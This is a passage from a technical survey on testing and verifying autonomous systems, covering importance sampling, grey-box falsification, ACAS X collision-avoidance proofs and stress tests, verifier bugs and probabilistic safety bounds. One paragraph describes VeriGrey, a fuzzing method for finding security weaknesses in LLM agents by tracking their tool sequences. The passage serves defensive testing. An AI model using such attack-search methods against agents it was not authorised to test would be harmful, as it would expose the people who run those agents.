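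In the pendulum experiment, the pendulum could fall to either side, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way and gave an estimate 54 per cent too low. Its ten trials differed by about 5 points, almost the same as the 6 points for the accurate method, so without the 10 million plain runs an engineer would have had no reason to distrust the estimate.

Both methods minimise the same KL divergence, so the difference probably comes from the range of distributions each proposal can represent. A single bell curve that ignores the state has to favour one direction. The state-dependent proposal in Delecki and colleagues' study pushes the pendulum whichever way it is already leaning, so it covers falls in both directions.

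Training can cause the same error. When Feng and colleagues let the policy collect its own training data, crashes became more frequent but the estimated crash rate was too low. They avoided this by collecting data with a separate, fixed policy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the problem in language models, where a proposal can make rare outputs more frequent overall while undersampling some that matter. The goal is a proposal that makes every such output more likely by a similar factor.

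Deliberate exploration makes the estimate more accurate. Moss and colleagues tested their three ways of choosing runs on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other, using 90 runs each time. The average error was 4 per cent with all three, 25 per cent without the exploratory one, and 94 per cent with boundary refinement alone.

Corso and colleagues list three other remedies that limit the harm from a bad proposal: adjusting the proposal wherever weights get too large, combining the estimate with one from plain Monte Carlo, and choosing the best of several estimators. A simple version of the second draws a tenth of the runs from p itself, which keeps every weight at 10 or below. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator guaranteed to reach a stated accuracy, at a stated confidence, with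 a finite number of samples. Any such guarantee requires a limit on the weights or their variance.

Limiting the weights doesn't reveal failures that the proposal misses. In a campaign of 100,000 runs, a tenth drawn from p makes 10,000 plain runs, which have only a 1 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million. If they include no failures, the 3/p rule limits the probability of whatever the proposal missed to 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times an estimate of one in a million. A tester relying on plain runs alone needs 3 million of them to show that nothing as common as one in a million is missing, however good the proposal is. A tester who can't do that many runs needs some knowledge of how the system works.

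## Grey-box methods that use partial knowledge of the system

Grey-box methods can use many kinds of partial knowledge, such as the braking rule, the list of driving modes or a record of which parts of the program run. Mostly this knowledge helps testers find failures in fewer simulations. Sometimes it lets them calculate a bound on the whole system's behaviour, with some statistical confidence.

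### A perfect camera and a blind one

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) avoid searching all of them by first working out when the camera matters. Their method requires the tester to know which component is the perception network and to be able to replace it in the simulator.

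Suppose a pedestrian stands still at the crossing and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the camera misses the pedestrian, a short-range radar triggers the brakes at 8 metres. The tester varies the car's speed v up to 15 metres per second and the starting gap up to 60 metres, and runs every combination on a grid twice:

- With a perfect camera, the car brakes at once. It stops more than 1 metre from the pedestrian if the starting gap is more than v²/12 + 1 metres.
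- With a camera that never detects anything, the car may not brake until 8 metres. It then also has to be travelling at less than 9.2 metres per second, or about 20 miles an hour.

Below 9.2 metres per second, the camera makes no difference. Above that speed, any starting gap larger than v²/12 + 1 is safe with the perfect camera and unsafe with the blind one. Dreossi and colleagues call these combinations of speed and gap the region of uncertainty. They make up about 30 per cent of the total here, and the tester needs to look for perception errors only among them. The calculation also shows that a car starting 40 metres away at 25 miles an hour hits or nearly hits the pedestrian only if the camera misses them for about 2.6 seconds, so a single bad image is harmless.

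Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car with a similar layout, in which the radar covered the first 30 metres and the camera everything beyond. They described each image by three numbers: the sideways position of a stationary car ahead, its distance and the brightness. In 1,000 sampled images, the classifier AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. One such error caused a collision when the tested car started 45 metres away at 27 miles an hour. When the stationary car was at the side of the image, AlexNet recognised it and the tested car stopped in time. A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error at a distance of less than 5 metres, where the car relies on radar. This error had no effect on safety, but a test of the network alone would have reported it.

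The method samples images, so it can miss errors, and Dreossi and colleagues don't claim that it proves safety. It can also leave out dangerous cases, because a camera that is sometimes wrong can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. If a pedestrian is walking towards the car's path, a car that never brakes may pass before the pedestrian reaches it, while a car that detects the pedestrian late may stop right in front of them. The search would leave this case out because it is safe with both a perfect camera and a blind one. A simpler version of the method searches every case that is safe with a perfect camera, which avoids this mistake but takes more work.

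### Gradients from a linearised model

A black-box optimiser must find by trial which changes bring a failure closer. With 100 disturbance values, it takes 101 runs to measure the effect of changing each one separately. A linearised model approximates how small changes in the state and the disturbance alter the next state. A tester can use it to calculate all 100 effects from one run.

Without wind, the lane-keeping car's distance x from the centre halves at every step. If a gust adds w, the new distance is 0.5x + w. The last gust moves the final position by its full amount, the one before by half and the one before that by a quarter. A program calculates these factors by starting with 1 at the end of the run and multiplying by 0.5 for each step back. The tester can therefore move the car furthest by making all the gusts push the same way, and late gusts have the most effect.

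*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) applies this calculation to systems with neural-network controllers. The method takes the linearisations from the modelling software Simulink, so it needs neither the system's equations nor the design of the network. After each run, it finds the moment that determined the robustness, works backwards from it and adjusts the whole input. Gradients lead only to the nearest minimum, so the method also uses random sampling or simulated annealing, and switches to gradients when that search stops making progress.

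The method was tested on a steam condenser whose pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run. Each method had 50 attempts of up to a minute.

| Method | Attempts that found a failure | Mean simulations | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with gradients | 50 | 87 | 16 s |
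| Simulated annealing with gradients | 50 | 62 | 13 s |

Each simulation took roughly twice as long with gradients, but the method still saved a lot of time overall. The failures violated the requirement only slightly, with an average robustness of about −0.002, so an engineer would want to rule out rounding errors in the simulator. The result also comes from only one system. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) identifies the lack of a comparison with the method of Dreossi and colleagues or with white-box testing as a weakness of the case studies.

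A tester may be able to learn similar information from data, as the black-box tool FReaK did when it found failures of a steam condenser in the falsification competition. FReaK's success suggests that supplied gradients aren't essential, though the two experiments may differ in their settings. The method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos also requires networks with smooth activation functions, so it would need an extension to handle ReLUs.

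### Feedback from the running program

A tester can also record what the program does during each run. Coverage-guided fuzzing, a common way to test ordinary software, randomly changes saved inputs and saves any changed input that makes the program take a branch no earlier input reached.

Suppose a fault in the braking software appears only when three nested conditions hold, and a random change satisfies each of them once in 100 tries. A fuzzer without feedback needs about a million tries to satisfy all three. Even where robustness is flat, feedback lets the fuzzer save an input that satisfies the outermost condition and change that input to satisfy the next, so it needs about 300 tries if later changes don't undo earlier ones.

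Branch coverage is much less useful for a neural network, because nearly every image passes through the same code whether or not the network detects the pedestrian. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, which are programs that let a language model decide which tools to use, such as a file reader or a file editor. An agent can behave very differently while the code around the model takes the same branches. VeriGrey therefore records the sequence of tools the agent uses and saves inputs that lead to a new sequence.

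Zhang and colleagues report that VeriGrey was 33 per cent more effective than a black-box baseline at finding security weaknesses on a standard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's language model. The feedback may not account for the whole gain, because VeriGrey also has a new way of changing the inputs, but the tool found clearly fewer weaknesses without the feedback. For a car, a tester might record the sequence of driving modes, or the order in which the software detects and loses objects. Even when new sequences stop appearing, the tester can't conclude that the system is safe, because two runs with the same sequence can end differently.

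### A network verifier inside a tree search

Tree search works poorly on camera images because there are too many possible disturbances to choose from. Even an image of 128 pixels has 10¹²⁸ possible disturbances if each pixel can change in ten ways. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reduced this choice to a single number at each step.

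The tested network steers a taxiing aircraft using one 128-pixel image a second. At each step, Monte Carlo tree search chooses a direction, left or right, and a limit δ on how much any pixel may change. Marabou, a neural-network verifier, then searches for the image within that limit that moves the rudder command furthest in the chosen direction. Marabou can only check yes-or-no queries, such as whether the command can move by at least 0.05, so the program runs ten queries in parallel and narrows the range about elevenfold each round.

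In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. The search made it drift more than 10 metres from the line. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the search found no failure at δ = 0.027, but the aircraft failed after 26 steps at 0.028 and after 11 steps at 0.040. Julian and colleagues report that their method found failures with more likely disturbances than the baselines did. One baseline replaced Marabou with 5,000 random image changes per step, which took about the same time.

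The search did not always find the most likely failure. With a limit of 0.035, the most likely failure it found had a log probability of −148 when it had only two options, full strength to the left or right. With six options, the log probability was −250, even though the six included the original two.

The probabilities are also doubtful, because they depend only on the size of the largest pixel change. Marabou finds the most damaging pattern of that size, which real noise would rarely produce. If the pattern requires each of the 128 pixels to change in a particular direction, random noise would match it about once in 3 × 10³⁸ images. The failures are real counterexamples in the simulator, but they don't show that ordinary camera noise is likely to drive the aircraft off the taxiway.

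For a single image, Marabou proves, within a small tolerance, that no disturbance up to δ moves the rudder further than the answer it returns. The tree search tries only some sequences, so the lack of a failure at 0.027 doesn't prove that the whole run is safe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does prove that a network keeps the aircraft on the runway in the same taxiing task. That proof covers the images that a trained generator can produce, which may not include the pixel noise used by Julian and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other.

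### Known driving modes and unknown motion

*DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) combines a known transition graph with a black-box simulator. The tester has to know the graph, which lists which driving modes can follow one another and when each switch can happen. For example, an overtaking car speeds up, changes lane and later moves back. The simulator provides the car's motion within each mode. *DRYVR* uses simulations to estimate how much the outcome varies between neighbouring starting states, and calculates reachable sets from this estimate.

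For each mode, the tool DryVR learns two constants, K and γ, that limit how fast two runs can move apart:

distance at time t ≤ K × e^(γt) × distance at the start

Suppose K = 1 and γ = 0.1, and the car may start anywhere in a 1-metre range. DryVR simulates a start in the middle, so every other start is at most 0.5 metres away. After 5 seconds, a car from any of those starts is within 0.82 metres of the simulated one, so a single run covers the whole range. DryVR draws a tube of this width around the run, uses the end of the tube as the starting set for the next mode and checks whether any tube touches an unsafe state. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the starting set and tries again.

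In one overtaking scenario, DryVR found the manoeuvre safe when the car in front started about 14 to 16 metres along the road, but found a counterexample when the starting range was 4 to 6.5 metres. Each analysis took less than four minutes on a laptop.

The "safe" result depends on the learned constants K and γ. Fan and colleagues show that with (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) random samples, the limit fails for less than a fraction ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, that is 300 samples. Their proof treats K and γ as fixed in advance, whereas DryVR fits them to the samples. Allowing for this fitting raises the number needed to about 470.

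A more serious gap is that their safety theorem requires the limit to hold in every case. In their experiments, limits learned from more than 20 runs held for over 99.9 per cent of test points, but the exceptions may be the dangerous cases. For example, two runs that start almost identically can diverge suddenly if the tyres skid in one and grip in the other. Having 95 per cent confidence in the learned limit therefore does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

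### Perception errors measured from data

A tester may know the controller and the vehicle's motion but not how the network that interprets camera images will behave. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues measure the network's errors and use them in a probabilistic model of the whole system. They divide the possible states into tiles, collect the network's estimates in each tile and count how often each estimate occurs. If an estimate occurs 190 times out of 200, for example, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 91 to 98 per cent.

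The model checker PRISM then calculates the lowest probability of success consistent with all these intervals. At the chosen level of confidence in the data, the system succeeds with at least this probability. Unlike a fixed limit on the size of the error, this approach allows for an occasional large mistake.

Peper and colleagues' simplest test was a simulated vehicle that had to reach a waypoint without hitting two barriers, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates in each, the guaranteed probability of success from the far corner was 69 per cent. The vehicle succeeded every time in separate runs under unchanged conditions, so the guarantee is very conservative. It also depends on tile width, and in one comparison it rose from 4 to 70 per cent when they made each tile a quarter narrower.

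The method needs more data as the tiles get smaller or the number of variables grows. With six variables instead of two, there would be 190 million tiles of the same relative size, and each would need its own sample of images.

The confidence level may also be overstated. The published algorithm widens its intervals to allow for the many possible estimates within a tile, but apparently not for the number of tiles, so the stated confidence seems to apply to each tile separately. At 95 per cent confidence per tile, up to 29 of the 576 tiles could contain an interval that misses the true probability. This may not matter in practice, because the model is very conservative in other ways.

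### What counts as grey-box

Corso and colleagues define a grey-box system only as one between a white box and a black box, which leaves some cases unclear. A tester who reads only the positions and speeds in the simulator's state is doing black-box testing, because these values describe the environment. The test becomes grey-box if the tester also uses the software's own estimate of the distance from that state. A tester who saves and restores the software's memory without examining it is still doing black-box testing.

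In other cases, whether a method is grey-box depends on what the system under test includes. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) uses "gray-box" for a known vehicle with an unknown controller. The tester has partial knowledge of the system if the complete car is under test, but if only the controller is, the test is black-box because the tester knows only the controller's environment. DryVR's tester, by contrast, knows the switching logic but not the vehicle's motion.

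The same algorithm can also be either grey-box or black-box, depending on how it gets its information. Yaghoubi and Fainekos point out that a program can estimate their linearisations numerically from simulator runs. The search would then work the same way but would be black-box, because it would use only inputs and outputs. Because the label is loose, a study is easier to judge if it lists exactly what the tester knew.

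### Wrong and outdated knowledge

If a tester uses incorrect knowledge of the system only to guide a search for failures, any failure found is still genuine, but the tester may search in the wrong places. A guarantee that relies on incorrect knowledge may be false.

Suppose a software update shortens the range at which the radar triggers the brakes from 8 to 5 metres, and nobody tells the testers. If the camera detects nothing, the car is now safe only below 6.9 metres per second, instead of 9.2. The old region of uncertainty excludes the speeds between these two, so the search misses camera errors there that could now cause a collision.

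The work a tester has to redo after an update depends on which part changed. If the maker retrains only the camera network, the region of uncertainty remains valid because the tester calculated it without the network. But the tester has to search for misclassified images again and collect new estimates for Peper and colleagues' model. If only the braking rule changes, the tester can keep the list of misclassified images but has to recalculate the region. DryVR can keep its learned limits if the update changes only the order of the driving modes, but new tyres or a heavier load would require new limits.

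Knowledge that a tool extracts from the current version of the system doesn't go out of date in this way. Linearisations and records of code branches come from the program as it runs, so the next test reflects the update. Black-box methods can have the same problem. The trained adversary in the maritime study, for example, scored far lower after the ship's avoidance manoeuvre changed.

A few simulations can sometimes expose an outdated assumption. In the radar example, the tester could switch off the camera and draw random cases from those that the old analysis called safe without it. About 23 per cent of those cases would now fail, so 20 runs would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure. So few runs are enough only because the change affects a large share of cases, and they would almost certainly miss a change that affected one case in 10,000.

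Peper and colleagues include a more general check. They collect new estimates, calculate for each tile the probability that the network's current error rates lie within the original intervals, and take the median over all tiles. In the waypoint test, the median was 0.65 to 0.78 under unchanged conditions and zero when they added a constant error large enough to cut the success rate to about 50 per cent or less. They left out smaller errors because they couldn't tell whether the original guarantee still applied, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check detects a modest change. The median can also hide a local problem, because it would hardly change if an update made the camera unreliable only in the few tiles nearest a crossing.

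## Formal, grey-box and black-box evidence compared

Aircraft collision avoidance allows an unusually direct comparison, because researchers have applied theorem proving, neural-network verification and black-box search to the same family of systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners already have to carry. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed to prevent near mid-air collisions (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). It looks up the score of each possible advisory for the current situation in a large table, and normally issues the one with the best score.

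### Proving when an advisory is safe

The ACAS X table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, too many for a theorem prover to handle directly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore proved a general condition for an advisory to be safe, then compared the table with it.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot immediately accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the other aircraft is more than about 4,950 feet away. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and stays level until then, the required distance grows by 4,000 feet.

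The theorem covers all such combinations of distance, height, speed and delay. It guarantees that no near collision occurs if every advisory meets the condition. It assumes that both aircraft fly in a straight line when seen from above, that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the pilot obeys within a set time.

Jeannin and colleagues then checked the 648 billion situations for which one prototype, run 13, stores scores in its table. This took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. They call it a thorough test instead of a verification because they checked only the stored situations, and ACAS X interpolates between them. They also assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were.

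The first condition required an advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. In about 15 billion situations, the advisory in the ACAS X table failed this condition although a safe alternative existed. Many of these cases were harmless, because ACAS X corrects its advice as an encounter develops. A second condition, which allows for a later correction, reduced the number to between 32 million and 899 million (at most 0.14 per cent of the situations), depending on how the pilot was assumed to fly. In another 11 to 14 billion, no available advisory met the condition.

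These figures do not measure danger directly, because an advisory that fails the condition may still be safe and the count is not weighted by how often each situation arises. But the comparison did expose unexpected behaviour in run 13, including cases where the advisory itself seemed to cause a near collision. The team also turned many of the failed situations into test encounters for the full system, which is a grey-box use of a formal result. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later extended this line of proof to hybrid games, which combine continuous motion with the choices of opposing players.

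### Proofs about the drone version

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, so engineers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One property required the network to advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

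Each property applied to between one and 45 of the networks, for a total of 171 combinations. The tool proved 130 of them, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. The combinations it resolved took about ten days of computing time in total. Later tools were much faster. In a test by the developers of a rival tool, Reluplex took 6.4 hours to check the property about the strong right turn. ReluVal, presented in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), took 217 seconds, and its successor Neurify, from *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), took 21 seconds.

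One counterexample exposed a real defect in a network. After advising a weak left turn, the network could give advice that disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

Each proof covers only a single pass through a network, so none of them could have shown that two aircraft stay apart.

### Searching the complete program

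Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X that the FAA supplied as compiled programs. In their simulator, every aircraft carried the system. A statistical model based on US radar data determined how pilots flew when they had no advisory. The sensors made no errors, and pilots always followed advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones usually after three.

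The search program simulated each of 100 two-aircraft encounters 2,000 times, varying the pilots' behaviour, and found a near collision in 18 of the encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per encounter, it found a near collision in 25 of 100 encounters. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, given the same computing time on a laptop, found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

In one typical failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same vertical speed to follow, so their vertical separation did not increase. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

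Lee and colleagues also ran the differential version of the method on 2,700 encounters. They found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. This agrees with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS.

The 18 successes in 100 searches do not estimate the probability of failure, because the search chose the pilots' behaviour and the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble. In one ordinary simulation study of 75 million encounters, about 3.6 in 10,000 led to a near collision when ACAS X was in use. The other 82 searches do not show that those encounters were safe.

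The three studies examined different things. Jeannin and colleagues analyzed the tables of run 13. Lee and colleagues searched the whole program of run 13, including its tracking and coordination, and compared run 15 with TCAS. The Reluplex proofs covered networks for drones.

The near collisions in run 13 don't contradict the theorem. Many of them involved a turn or a sudden change in vertical speed by the other aircraft, and the theorem excludes both. An engineer needs both results, because the theorem covers infinitely many encounters but only ones in which the aircraft fly straight, while the search included turns but simulated only 200,000 two-aircraft runs.

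### Two methods on the same models

*Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) avoids this difficulty by applying both methods to the same models and requirements. An aerospace and defence company supplied 11 Simulink models with a total of 92 requirements. The company had put faults in the models, based on mistakes it had seen in the past.

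The formal tool, QVTrace, translates a model and a requirement into logic and uses a solver to check whether any input breaks the requirement. If the problem is too large, it checks only the first k time steps. The black-box method, hill climbing, changes an input at random and keeps the change if robustness falls. The researchers ran it 30 times per requirement, with 150 steps per run.

| Model | Requirements | Proved | Violations found by QVTrace | Violations found by testing |
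|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two connected liquid tanks | 32 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| State machine that switches on an autopilot | 13 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Aircraft autopilot with aircraft and wind | 11 | – | – | 5 |
| Controllers without the machine they control | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Rotation calculations | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Allocation of control surfaces | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Small neural network | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
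| All 11 models | 92 | 41 | 23 | 40 |

Testing found every violation that QVTrace found and 17 more. Five of these were in the autopilot, which QVTrace couldn't translate. After the researchers removed the wind and simplified the continuous equations, QVTrace could analyse the autopilot, but not check requirements that depend on the changed parts. The other 12 violations occurred later in the run than QVTrace could check. For the liquid tanks, its limit was between about 90 and 260 time steps, while the missed violations appeared at around 500 to 1,000. When the researchers made the tanks smaller, so that they filled sooner, QVTrace found all 11.

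Testing was less dependable than the total of 40 suggests. Nine of the violations appeared in fewer than half of the 30 runs, and three of them in only one run. Two of those three were in the state machine, where QVTrace took 0.18 seconds on average to find a violation. If a run has a 1 in 30 chance of finding a fault, ten runs will miss it 71 per cent of the time. Testing was also slower than proof, with an average run taking 5.8 minutes, and 30 runs nearly three hours, while the average proof took 0.63 seconds.

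Testing found no violations of 52 requirements. QVTrace proved 41 of them, and the other 11 remain open. The test results alone do not distinguish the proved requirements from the open ones.

Nejati and colleagues recommend trying model checking first, because it is quick when it works, and then testing whatever remains. That seems right for components of this kind, although the study compared only one commercial tool with one simple search method. *Requirements-driven Slicing of Simulink Models Using LLMs* (2024) reports that model checkers still had difficulty with Simulink five years later, and used testing for that reason.

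### Properties that don't capture safety

Both a proof and a search take the property as given. If it is too strict, engineers waste time on harmless violations. Of the 36 counterexamples Reluplex found, 35 violated the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The engineers later decided the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Jeannin and colleagues' first condition was also too strict, which they learned by running the failed cases through the full system.

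A property that is too loose is more dangerous because it produces no alarm. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 such cases since the start of the school year. Testing before release evidently hadn't prevented this. A search that scored drives only by the distance to the nearest pedestrian would have rated such a drive as safe whenever no one was nearby. A proof that the car never hits anyone wouldn't show that it stops for the bus either.

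### Models that don't match the world

Jeannin et al. and Lee et al. both assumed that pilots follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. Neither the theorem nor the simulator includes a controller who contradicts the system, so neither study could have found such a failure.

A simulator can also make a system look worse than it is. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues a first advisory, but Lee and colleagues' simulator leaves out the effect of these warnings. They therefore think the sudden manoeuvres behind some of their simulated near collisions are even rarer than the model predicts.

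A false report of failure is easier to catch than a false report of safety. An engineer can replay a reported failure in a better simulator, or sometimes on a test track, and discard it if it doesn't recur. With a false report of safety there is no failure to replay, so the best available check is to recreate real drives or flights in the simulator and compare the results. This works well for ordinary behaviour, but there are few recordings of the rare events that matter most.

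### Errors in the verifiers

Software can also report a wrong proof. Many verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it exceeded one in a million, but its developers said this did not guarantee soundness. When the developers of Neurify ran Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, a rounding bug made it report false counterexamples for two networks that were safe. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on the reported input.

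False proofs are harder to notice, because if one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to have counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. It contains 26 models and 206 problems with such hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of these problems is wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in three well-known verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

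Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed a set of such problems for the 2025 verification competition. The networks in this benchmark are small, so it may not reveal errors that occur only in large ones. A bug in one version of a tool doesn't invalidate all its other proofs, and developers can fix bugs once they know about them. But verifiers don't yet routinely produce proofs that a separate program can check, so accepting a property as proved usually means trusting a complicated piece of software.

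### Proving a limit on the failure probability

He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that nobody can prove a self-driving car safe in every real situation, and that simulation alone may underestimate the risk. They propose instead to prove that the failure probability is below a threshold θ, and to lower the threshold as the system improves.

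One method splits the possible runs into two parts. Formal verification proves that no failure occurs in one part, and statistical testing covers the other. For example, if a car may fail at most once in a million pedestrian crossings and a proof covers 99 per cent of crossings, the car can fail in up to one in 10,000 of the remaining crossings and still meet the limit. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 test runs from the remainder without a failure, instead of 3 million from all crossings.

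The tests take place in a simulator, so He and colleagues add allowances for error. The failure probability is below θ if

measured failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ

The sampling error comes from the limited number of runs. The system error comes from differences between the simulated car and the real one, and the environment error comes from differences between the simulated roads, weather and people and the real ones.

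The last two terms are the weak point. Suppose that low sun blinds the camera and causes a collision once in 100,000 crossings, but the simulator has no low sun. The real failure probability is then at least ten times the threshold, and no number of simulated runs will reveal it. He et al. acknowledge that both errors are hard to calculate. They suggest comparing simulated and real data and improving the simulator where the two differ most, but have no general method for reliably bounding either error. Measuring the environment error directly would require knowing how often rare dangers occur in the real world, which is much of what the test was meant to find out.

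The formula is hardly controversial, since any estimate is safe if one adds the full amount by which it could be wrong. It is useful because it makes the tester state each allowance separately. But "provable" is too strong a word while two of the allowances rest on judgement.

People who respond to the car cause a further problem. He and colleagues would treat these people's behaviour as adversarial, within limits set by law and knowledge of the field, and calculate the risk in a reasonable worst case. This brings back some of the caution they criticise in formal methods. A limit on average risk can also hide danger concentrated on one group. For example, a car that fails once in a million crossings might fail only when wheelchair users are crossing.

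Someone also has to choose the threshold θ. He et al. cite one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft. For self-driving cars, their example is the level of risk that half the respondents to a survey would accept. Statistics can show whether a car meets that threshold, but not whether people who would reject the risk should be exposed to it.

### What regulators accept

Regulators generally combine several kinds of evidence. In September 2018 RTCA, a US body that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Developers had simulated tens of millions of encounters to measure its performance, and Lee and colleagues say their stress tests contributed to the certification case. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a supplement, DO-333, that lets developers replace some tests with formal proof.

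A proof could support part of a car's safety case under the new UN rules, but it wouldn't replace the simulation, track tests and road trials the rules require. The school-bus recall also shows that evidence from after deployment matters.

A regulator often has no access to a system's internals. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation. The regulator writes safety rules in signal temporal logic, watches the robot perform and calculates the robustness of each run. For each rule, the regulator then summarises the results as the total robustness, the worst value and the average violation. If five runs have robustness 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.9, the total is 0.5, the worst value is −0.9 and the average violation, taken over the two negative values, is −0.5. A worst value far below the average violation suggests a rare but severe failure that deserves separate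 study.

Sakano and colleagues tried the method on a simulated racing game, Mario Kart, and on a small mobile robot. They used the scores to retrain the driving policies, and the rate at which runs satisfied the rules rose by an average of 43.8 per cent across six rules, but the worst violation became less severe for only three of them.

ROVER gives a regulator a precise way to state rules and to tell a manufacturer which ones its robot breaks. It doesn't search for rare failures, as Sakano and colleagues acknowledge. They evaluated 100 runs in the racing game, and even 100 runs without a violation would show only that the failure probability is probably below 3 per cent. The total can also be positive when some runs fail badly, as in the example. Once a manufacturer trains its robot on the regulator's rules, a good score on those rules is weaker evidence about anything the rules leave out.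 A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some rules and test situations secret.

The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | Access needed | Output | Guarantee | Scale | Main way of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving, model checking and reachability analysis | Full model | Proof; sometimes a counterexample | No failure in the model | Components and simplified systems | The model or its assumptions don't match the world |
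| Neural-network verification | Network weights | Proof or counterexample | The property holds for all inputs in a stated set | Millions of parameters, usually for one pass | The property says too little about the whole system, or the verifier has a bug |
| Grey-box methods | Some internals | Failures, or a limit on risk | None from a search; a limit depends on the data and the known parts | Up to complete simulated systems | The tester's knowledge is wrong or out of date |
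| Falsification | Inputs and outputs; state for some methods | Counterexamples | Each failure is real in the simulator; finding none proves nothing | Any system that runs in a simulator | The search misses a failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | Inputs or random seeds, and a probability model | Likely failures | Same as for falsification | Complete programs | The probability model is wrong |
| Rare-failure estimation | Inputs, outputs and a probability model | Failure probability with a margin of error | Statistical, within the simulator | Complete systems, with enough runs | The sampling misses a whole kind of failure |
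| Provable probabilistic safety | A model of the part to be proved, a simulator and real-world data | Upper limit on the failure probability | Statistical, if the limits on model error are right | A proposal for complete vehicles | The simulator's errors are larger than assumed |
| ROVER | Observed runs | Scores for each rule | None beyond the observed runs | Any robot whose behaviour can be recorded | The runs are too few to include rare failures |
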